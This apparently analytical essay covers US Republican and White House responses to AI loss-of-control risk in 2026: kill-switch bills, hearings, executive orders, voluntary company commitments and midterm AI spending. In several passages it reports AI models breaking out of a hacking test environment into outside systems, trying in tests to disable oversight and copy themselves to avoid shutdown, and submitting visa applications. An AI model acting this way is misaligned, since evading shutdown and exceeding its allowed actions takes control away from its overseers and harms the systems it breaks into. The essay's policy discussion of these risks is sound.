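Recklessness could be difficult to prove in a case like the July attack. OpenAI said the break-in happened during an evaluation that measured its models' hacking abilities by prompting them to pursue advanced techniques. A victim's lawyer could argue that it was reckless to tell a powerful model to hack in a test environment that failed to contain it. OpenAI could reply that it had sealed the environment and that a careful developer should measure such abilities, and a jury might accept either argument.

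Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee that criminal law has a similar problem. Hacking laws often require prosecutors to prove intent, a standard legislators wrote with human criminals in mind. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if the developer was careful. He also thought victims could already sue under state tort law, and that the FTC could enforce its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Strict liability would give developers a stronger reason to prevent escapes, but it would also raise the cost of building AI, which most of Hawley's Republican colleagues want to avoid.

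### Who should control the off switch?

Two other Republicans have sponsored bills to make sure someone can shut down a dangerous model. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or fully shut them down, and to report incidents and preserve the records, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

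Under the bipartisan "kill switch" bill, the secretary of homeland security could order an AI system shut down after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. According to FindLaw, the events that would allow such an order include an obvious loss of control, a threat to national security, at least ten deaths, damage above $100 million, and signs that a system is hiding its abilities or evading a shutdown. A company would face fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

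The bill fits poorly with Cruz's theory that safety rules protect big companies from small ones. FindLaw puts the bill's thresholds at $500 million in annual revenue or $100 million in computing power for a model. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the revenue test somewhat differently, but on either account the cost would fall on the largest developers, not on a small start-up. Cruz could still object that the thresholds might fall later, or that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would write the detailed rules on coverage, might apply them more broadly.

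Moran presented the bill as compatible with fast progress. AI "is going to keep advancing, and it should", he said, but "stewardship" meant that people must remain able to control what they build. Mark Beall, whose AI Policy Network supports the bill, compared it to brakes, which let drivers go faster because they know they can stop. This argument is probably the most promising way to win Republican support for a loss-of-control bill, because Republicans can accept it without opposing Trump's case for developing AI quickly.

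A kill switch works only if the developer can still reach the system. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which also supports the bill, said that models in controlled tests had tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. If a model succeeded, the copy would keep running even if the developer turned off all its own machines. FindLaw also questions whether anyone could shut down a system that had already escaped. A kill switch is therefore most useful before a system escapes, and depends on somebody noticing the problem in time.

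Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the shutdown switch with AI companies. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported that Kennedy thought the bill was the only AI idea Congress could pass in the near term. A company-run switch gives federal officials less power than a government-run one, which should appeal to Republicans, but it relies on a company to shut down its own product during a crisis. The company might hesitate, especially if its rivals kept running theirs.

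On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. Paul objected, warning that Congress could kill innovation by rushing to act before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. The next day he told reporters that regulating a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He wanted Congress to hear from people in the industry and debate the rules first.

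Paul's complaint about procedure was reasonable, since senators should normally examine a bill before they pass it, but it would be stronger if Senate leaders had scheduled a debate. Kennedy blamed more than one colleague, saying there was "no appetite in my caucus to do anything". He is a Republican senator describing his own caucus, so his account is a better guide to the party's mood than Paul's single objection.

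### What does the FRONTIER Act offer Republicans?

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act began with three Republican sponsors, more than any of the other bills did. It would replace state frontier safety laws with federal duties, so Republicans who want preemption have a reason to support it even if they think the danger is remote.

Judging by its origins, this bill would also interfere the least with a company's decision to release a model. Simple News Channel's *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026) noted that the sponsors' June proposal stopped short of a mandatory government review of new frontier models. Reports and audits can show outsiders that a model has tried to escape, but someone else would need the power to act on that information.

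Obernolte has also questioned the administration when it used such power without clear rules. In June the Commerce Department briefly restricted access to two Anthropic models. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another Republican sponsor of the bill, joined two Democrats in asking the department what risk it had seen, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. Their letter is consistent with the view that Congress should set the rules in advance, as Obernolte's bill would do.

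The main bills differ most in who could stop a dangerous model.

| Bill | Republican sponsor | Who could stop a model? | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley | The Energy Department, but only if the developer refused to take part in testing | Senate Commerce Committee |
| Liability for rogue agents | Hawley | Nobody in advance; courts could punish harm afterward | Introduced in the Senate |
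| AI Kill Switch Act | Moran | The secretary of homeland security | Introduced in the House |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy | The company | Paul blocked it on the Senate floor |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte | The June draft had no mandatory review | House committee |

### What happened at Hawley's hearing?

On September 30, 2026, Hawley held the fullest Republican-led hearing on loss of control. He chairs a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that mainly handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that senators wanted to know what rules Congress should write and how the government could protect its own computer systems.

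Hawley chose witnesses who study how AI systems misbehave. Chris Painter is president of METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* scenario Vance had read, now leads the AI Futures Project. Ohm and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems from hackers, also testified. Hawley had also invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

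Hobbhahn's recommendations addressed the main gap in S. 2938. He wanted mandatory evaluations while a company is developing a model and using it internally, the stage at which the July break-ins happened. He also wanted companies to preserve each agent's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces as it works, so investigators could trace what it did and why. That record would also help a court decide whether a developer had ignored warning signs.

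Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues talked about China instead. Scott said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged "the fears that come along" with AI, but said the country must keep innovating and not fall behind. Neither senator answered Hobbhahn. The hearing was about American companies' agents breaking into computer systems, and a lead over China would not prevent another break-in. The senators could have raised the legitimate question of whether testing during development would take too much time, but Roll Call does not report that they did.

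Senator Ashley Moody of Florida's position was less clear. She spoke about fraud and harm to children, which are more familiar Republican concerns, but she also asked the witnesses how Congress could require incident reports and more openness from the industry. Her questions didn't commit her to any policy, but they suggest that some Republicans might support reporting rules before they would support testing or shutdown powers.

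Democrats on the subcommittee pushed for mandatory standards. A day after AI executives signed voluntary promises at the White House, Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said such promises would not be enough. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* described support for civil and criminal liability as bipartisan. Senators from both parties did press for it, but Hawley was its main Republican advocate at the hearing.

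### Has a Republican-led chamber ever voted on loss of control?

No Republican-led chamber has held a recorded vote on a bill devoted to loss of control. The 99–1 vote in July 2025 concerned state laws, and Paul's objection ended Kennedy's attempt before senators could vote. In the week of Kennedy's attempt, Republican leaders did make time for an AI issue that voters were complaining about, and the House passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centers.

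Johnson had already signaled that the House would do nothing more on AI before leaving for a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". In the Senate, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect Kennedy's bill, Hawley's testing bill, or the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders wanted to advance.

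Kennedy predicted that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. So far he appears to have been right. As of early December, none of the five bills has become law, and there is no sign of a floor vote on any of them. Any bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

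Democrats will then control the House, and Johnson will no longer decide what comes to its floor. Lieu has privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI, which could give his and Moran's bill a hearing. Democrats still can't make law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes. But they can call a vote on a kill switch or mandatory testing, and Republicans who told reporters in September that the danger was no hoax would have to vote for or against these measures.

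## Has the White House moved toward safeguards?

The White House has done more about frontier models than Congress has, but nearly everything it has asked of AI companies is voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting them to submit new models for federal testing. Six companies signed safety commitments at the White House in September, and a task force began work in October. Each measure came closer than the last to addressing loss of control, even though Trump called the danger a hoax during the same period. None lets officials stop a company from building or releasing a dangerous model.

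### Why did Trump hold back the May order?

The testing order grew out of concern about hacking. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that was so good at breaking into computer systems that the company limited its release, fearing attacks on critical infrastructure. Officials from several departments then spent weeks negotiating an executive order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a draft under which companies could have chosen to give national security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated their support.

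Trump called off the signing on May 21, while executives he had invited to the ceremony were traveling to Washington. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Sacks had phoned Trump that day. Sacks had stepped down as AI czar in March, but he attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, he then told Trump that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and slow down new models, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls. Opponents of the order also reportedly tried to get Vance's staff to raise objections.

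There is good evidence that this lobbying worked. It rests on press accounts of private calls, but the calls came just before the decision, and Trump gave the same reason Sacks had been giving for a year. The industry was divided. Musk and Zuckerberg, who were also developing advanced models, helped stop a plan that two of the leading developers supported.

The populist wing did not get the safeguards it wanted this time. More than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, had asked that same week for mandatory testing and government approval, but Trump shelved even a voluntary plan.

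### What did the June order change?

Trump signed a revised order on June 2, without a ceremony. It cut the period for government access before release from 90 days to 30. According to Wang Daning in the Chinese military newspaper *China Defense News*, some in the industry had wanted 14 days, and 30 was the White House's compromise. A clause in the order, quoted in UPI's *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*, bars reading it as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement".

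Reporters disagreed about how much Trump had conceded. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) called the May version broader, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the two versions "nearly identical". Both had the same basic design, which relied on companies to volunteer. But the signed order cut testers' time with each model by two-thirds, which matters if they find something that takes weeks to investigate.

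The licensing clause resolved Sacks's first objection but could not fully resolve his second. A later president can replace the order, and Congress can pass a law regardless of it. Once federal agencies know how to test frontier models, a later government that wanted to make testing compulsory would have much less to set up.

The order gave several agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, 60 days to design the system, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The NSA would administer classified benchmarks of hacking ability, and a model that scored high enough would become a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called this the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier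 models before deployment. Daily, Halse and colleagues' *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) noted that the White House denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models.

The benchmarks measure how well a model can hack, not whether it would do so against its makers' wishes. In the order, Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI, including those who use AI agents to access data for a crime, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

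An official said in early August that the testing framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many of the framework's details remained confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test would help both hackers and companies that wanted to train their models to pass it. But the secrecy also prevents the public from judging how thorough the testing is.

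### Which officials want rules?

The argument over the order showed that administration officials disagreed about whether to regulate and who would be in charge. By September, according to an Atlantic report that Raw Story summarized, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seemed open to regulation, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the federal government not to interfere.

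"Open to regulation" could mean many things. In May, Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested that the administration would license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". She may have changed her mind over the summer, or wanted something lighter than licensing all along. Bessent's position is easier to trace because he led much of the government's response to Mythos, and his concern appears to have started with hacking. No public record shows either Wiles or Bessent asking for a law about loss of control.

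Lutnick's reported opposition to regulation is consistent with his lobbying for the ban on state AI laws in 2025, but his department has been less consistent. Commerce contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models that companies share voluntarily. Kahn cites a Washington Post account of the department fighting to keep that role while intelligence agencies tried to take it over. The agencies had a strong argument, since the center's experts do not always have access to classified information or advanced knowledge of hacking. The June order gave the benchmarks to the NSA. Commerce also intervened directly that month by briefly restricting access to two Anthropic models.

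The administration had already used this sort of power on Mythos. Kahn cites press reports that the White House blocked Anthropic from giving the model to more companies, on national security grounds. It did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although OpenAI and a British government institute tested that model and found it almost as capable. Officials would not accept licensing as a general rule, but Kahn called their treatment of Mythos "a kind of ad hoc licensing process".

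In a separate dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic after it refused to drop safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous killing. The dispute was mainly about whether the government or the developer decides how to use AI. But it also shows that the cabinet can't be divided simply into supporters and opponents of safety, because an official can want the government to have great power over AI companies and still object to the limits those companies put on their models.

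### What did the companies promise on September 29?

Fifteen days after his first posts about a hoax, Trump met AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed under SpaceX. As Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the terms, each company promised four things:

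- controls to monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned
- staff with enough authority to keep its models from hacking into systems
- assessments by outside auditors
- an independent committee of its board to review reports on the controls

These terms come much closer to addressing loss of control than the June order did. The companies promised to monitor alignment, and their promise about hacking covers what went wrong in July. The auditors would also examine a company's continuing controls, not only a finished model shortly before release, so they might notice a problem during development.

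The White House announced no way to enforce the promises, so a company that broke them would risk embarrassment and the president's anger, but not a fine. Trump called the promises "morally binding". Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026) quotes him comparing the document to a constitution and calling it "a form of protection". According to Roll Call, the document makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely".

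Trump's explanation to reporters suggested that he was still thinking about misuse. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into the models because they were so complex, even though the agreement depends on outside auditors. He believed that people would use the models for good, and said that when they did not, "we are going to nab them". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do it, which can pursue criminals who use AI but can't arrest a model that acts on its own.

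In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a path toward self-regulation but said it left questions unanswered. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argued that the agreement also needed rules for auditors, because careful audit firms would otherwise lose business to careless ones. Auditors have a commercial interest in such rules, but the objection is sound because each company chooses and pays its own auditor and has reason to prefer an undemanding one.

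News about OpenAI that day also raised doubts about internal controls. The New York Times reported, in Duball's summary, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. If so, OpenAI had staff who saw the danger but lacked a way to make executives listen. A board committee could help if its members hear from staff directly.

The agreement probably came about because the July break-ins and the warnings from Anthropic's staff had made it awkward for Trump to do nothing, and because the companies themselves were asking for outside scrutiny. The evidence that the companies influenced the agreement is strongest for its terms. These include a version of the independent oversight that Amodei had asked for, but not industry-wide regulation or an international agreement. Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start". Amodei said afterward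 that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were "still under discussion".

### What can the Super Intelligence Force do?

Stan reported that Trump promised in a September 19 post to appoint a new AI czar and create an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force, a military branch that Congress established. On October 4 he instead announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of existing officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

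Trump had recently asked his followers to vote on a new name for artificial intelligence, and the task force calls all AI developers "SI companies", so its name does not mean that it was set up to deal with superintelligence.

Clayton's three deputies are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense; and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. The list includes some of the populists' allies, but consultation does not give them a vote.

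Before it had formally met, the task force told AI companies to report rogue behavior and fix it immediately. It was responding to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the instruction a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

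This step has the clearest connection to an AI incident of any the administration has taken. It is also the most plainly about loss of control, since the companies were to report what their models did, not what their customers did. Its legal force is doubtful. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15. But the treatment of Mythos showed that officials can make trouble for a company without a new law, so executives would be unwise to ignore the warning.

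At that meeting the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, or until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, would run a working group on the September commitments. Michael would build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safety limits). This could be the group's most useful work, because the first warning of the Hugging Face attack in July came from the victim. A reporting system that works might get such news to officials sooner, if developers notice the problem and are willing to admit it.

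The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the report will cover cyberattacks and the protection of critical infrastructure, biological threats and other dual-use technology, and "model control and accountability". That last subject is the closest the administration has come to putting loss of control on its official agenda. Sacks may treat the subject fairly, but he argued in 2025 that events had disproved the theory of a fast takeoff, and he helped stop the May order.

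On December 3 the companies that had signed the September commitments accepted dates for them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, gives the schedule from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
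| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

The dates make the promises easier to check, but some deadlines are easy to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic already employ people to study the safety of their models, so the first deadline may require little of them. A company must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies will also write their own minimum standards, so they could meet every deadline with standards too weak to prevent another escape.

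### What did Trump say in November?

Trump's statements in November 2026 seemed mixed on safeguards. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). This was at least a change of tone from his September posts.

Trump then discussed AI with Xi in Shenzhen. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after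 the talks.

The talks matter because they address Trump's main objection to safeguards, which is that rules would hand the lead to China. Rules that also bind China should worry him much less. After an earlier summit in September, the two governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could be valuable if a model escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other. But neither government has yet described any limit on what its developers may build, or a way for the other to check compliance.

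The reported military agreement addresses only part of the risk of losing control of AI. It would stop governments from deliberately delegating certain decisions to machines, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone delegating that decision to them. The agreement is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic, which began partly because the company refused to let its models kill without human involvement.

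On November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). This is consistent with what he had said two weeks earlier if "guardrails" means voluntary promises and "robust regulation" means binding law. He had accepted voluntary promises and rejected binding law all year.

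### Has the policy really changed?

The administration began 2026 by attacking a Utah bill on frontier safety, and by the end of the year it was asking companies to monitor alignment and report rogue models. Trump may have changed his mind about the danger, but the officials who work for him may have changed their views more than he has. When he explained the September commitments, he talked about catching bad users, and he has not said what he thinks might happen if people could not stop a model.

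Another explanation is that Trump was adjusting to voters. The companies signed their commitments five weeks before the midterms, and the task force followed a few days later, when most Americans thought he had handled AI poorly. Wang also thought that Trump signed the June order partly to calm public opposition to AI, but offered no inside evidence. The timing doesn't prove this explanation, because the campaign coincided with the warnings from Anthropic's staff, and Trump might have acted in September without an election. The explanation also fits the first and last steps poorly, since officials drafted the May order in response to Mythos and the task force set its deadlines a month after Republicans had lost. Voters probably affected how much Trump publicized his safeguards more than whether his officials worked on them.

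Voluntary measures seem to have protected the original policy of avoiding binding rules. Trump accepted testing only after the order ruled out licensing, and he accepted audits only as a promise from the companies. Duball described the September pact as a stopgap in place of federal legislation that Trump still opposed, although the White House had asked Congress in March for a light national standard that would override state laws. Voluntary measures also let Republican leaders answer Hawley by saying that the companies have already agreed to audits and that Congress should wait for the results.

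Even this reading leaves out the times officials applied real pressure, such as over Mythos, the two other Anthropic models and the visa applications. Those actions were responses to national security concerns or particular incidents, and did not depend on polls or the populist wing. They suggest that the White House has few general rules and intervenes when it chooses. That is roughly what Trump meant when he said that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed.

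The populists have gained less from this than a group their size might expect. No report credits their May letter with reviving the testing order, and the signed order expressly ruled out what they had asked for. Mythos and the later incidents best explain why there are safeguards at all, and company lobbying is the best-documented influence on how weak they are.

Pressure from the White House can work faster than a law, but it depends on officials hearing about problems in time and treating every company alike. The handling of Mythos and GPT-5.5 suggests that they do neither. A legal duty to report escapes would reduce both problems, and it would be modest compared with the bills already before Congress. If the task force recommends that duty in February and Trump supports it, the case that he has changed his mind will be much stronger.

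## Did money and the 2026 midterms favor either side?

The money and the election gave Republicans reasons to rethink data centers, but few to change their position on losing control of AI. Groups funded by the AI industry helped several Republicans win primaries, mostly with advertisements that avoided the subject of AI. In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters angry about prices, Trump and data centers could vote on those issues without deciding whether AI could escape human control.

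### What could a Republican candidate gain or lose?

A Republican in a safe seat can lose it only in a primary, so donors and Trump matter more than the general public. A candidate who sided with the accelerationists could hope for help from a rich campaign group and would not contradict the president. A candidate who wanted mandatory testing of frontier models would agree with most Republican voters, but hardly any of them vote on that issue, and the same campaign group might pay for ads against that candidate.

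Money can therefore influence Republican politicians without changing anyone's mind about AI, because the politicians know who paid for an advertisement even if voters never find out.

Republicans in competitive seats also needed votes from independents, many of whom were angry about data centers and electricity bills. The easiest response was to oppose a local project or promise to protect household bills, and candidates could do either without saying anything about frontier models.

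### Who paid for the AI campaign groups?

Most of the money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the network had raised more than $140 million by April 2026.

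Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. The nonprofit Public First Action received $20 million from Anthropic and has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead it, told CNBC that companies "can't just release [AI models] into the wild with no government concern". In July it announced a $15 million project to build support for safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

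Anthropic funds Public First, but its support probably reduces the group's credibility with Republicans somewhat, since Sacks and Trump have both attacked the company or its chief executive. Opponents could easily portray a Republican who accepted the group's help as Anthropic's candidate.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White, which Stan cites. That is about a fifth of the more than $400 million that Musk alone gave in the midterms. Nearly 30% of the super PAC money went to one Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on frontier safety, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally. The result may still scare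 legislators who are considering sponsoring a similar law.

Overall, pro-AI groups favored Republicans. By late October, they had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to federal filings reviewed in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. They also spent over $1 million supporting a Texas Republican, Carlos De La Cruz Jr., but their attacks were lopsided enough to make AI safety look like a Democratic cause, which would undercut the effort to win over conservatives.

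### What were the advertisements about?

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reported on Election Day that the super PACs of Leading the Future and Public First had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, on television and digital ads that "largely avoided" AI. One ad, described by The Texas Tribune (2026), presented Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate who had been a lawyer for Musk, as a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI. Some of the groups also had names that did not indicate their purpose, such as Defending Our Values PAC.

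Both networks had reason to avoid the subject of AI, because few voters ranked it among their main concerns and those who did were often hostile to the industry. Late in the campaign, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described AI super PACs changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Because of this, a win for a candidate backed by either network is very weak evidence of what Republican voters think about AI. Someone who voted for Gober because he seemed loyal to Trump, for example, was not endorsing light regulation of frontier models.

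A few smaller groups did campaign on AI directly. Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, ran advertisements about candidates' AI positions in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. It also backed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Michigan, who wanted to ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level agency for AI. His was one of the few races in which a candidate raised something close to loss of control with voters. But he tied AI to jobs and affordability, so even his race was a poor test of whether fear of superintelligence wins votes.

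### Did AI money win Republican primaries?

Leading the Future began by backing candidates in three Republican House primaries in March, two in Texas and one in North Carolina, and all three won. It spent at least $500,000 on each race, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), and all three seats were safely Republican. The network then promised $1.5 million to help Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, Fox News reported. In Florida, it funded a PAC for Byron Donalds, the Republican congressman running to succeed DeSantis as governor, according to a report carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026).

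CNBC later reported that Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates from both parties, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet faced voters.

This record is weaker evidence of the money's influence than it appears. A group that wants grateful allies in Congress will back candidates who are likely to win anyway. Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan, for example, and his endorsements probably helped them more than the industry's money did. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing these candidates with similar ones who did not receive it.

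Two other Republicans, both incumbent senators, lost primaries despite the industry's support. Citation Needed, White's project, lists $192,567 in direct contributions from AI companies and executives to Senator John Cornyn of Texas and $141,000 to Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. AI was not the deciding issue in either race.

The primary most relevant to loss of control was in Utah. Doug Fiefia, the state legislator whose frontier safety bill the White House had called "unfixable", won in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). A Republican could therefore defy the administration on frontier models and still win a primary. This was one state contest, and voters may have known or cared little about the bill. Still, his win is better evidence than Leading the Future's victories because he had taken a public position on frontier safety.

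### Why did most of the Republicans they backed lose in November?

In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support her, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan also cites *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

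But 2026 was a bad year for nearly every Republican in a close race. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) reported that Democrats had gained seven Senate seats by the morning after the election, and that independents had favored Democratic House candidates by 56% to 39%. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) described most voters as exhausted and exasperated by Trump. Any group that supported Republicans in competitive seats was going to lose most of those races, whatever its views on AI.

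*Fortune*'s tally also leaves out the easy wins. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. The candidates it supported probably won more often overall than in the closest races.

Citation Needed's records allow a rough correction for the wave. They include a list of candidates who received direct contributions from the industry but no tracked help from AI super PACs, along with the race ratings that the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, gave in late October. Six Republicans on the list had a decided general election:

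| Cook rating | Republicans who won | Republicans who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Solid or likely Republican | Mike Johnson, Tom Cotton, Ashley Moody | None |
| Toss-up | None | Mike Lawler |
| Leaning or likely Democratic | None | Zach Nunn, Michael Whatley |

All eight Democrats on the list who reached the general election also won, in seats that Cook rated likely or solidly Democratic. Apart from Lawler's toss-up, every decided race on the list went to the party favored in Cook's rating, whichever party's candidate had received the industry's money. The results show no sign of a large penalty for taking the money, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest one.

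South Carolina is harder to dismiss because it is normally a safe Republican state. But the money may have come because Graham was already in trouble, rather than causing that trouble. Rouhandeh saw the unusual spending on Graham as the act of an industry desperate to keep its allies, not a reward for an outstanding champion. Democrats also did well in other Republican states, winning Senate seats in Texas and Ohio.

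Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) seems to offer stronger evidence against the accelerationists. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. But the article does not give the share of boosters among Republicans who won in similar seats. If 80% of all Republicans in those seats were boosters, a random group of 15 would include at least 13 boosters about 40% of the time. If only 60% were, that would happen about 3% of the time, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the result.

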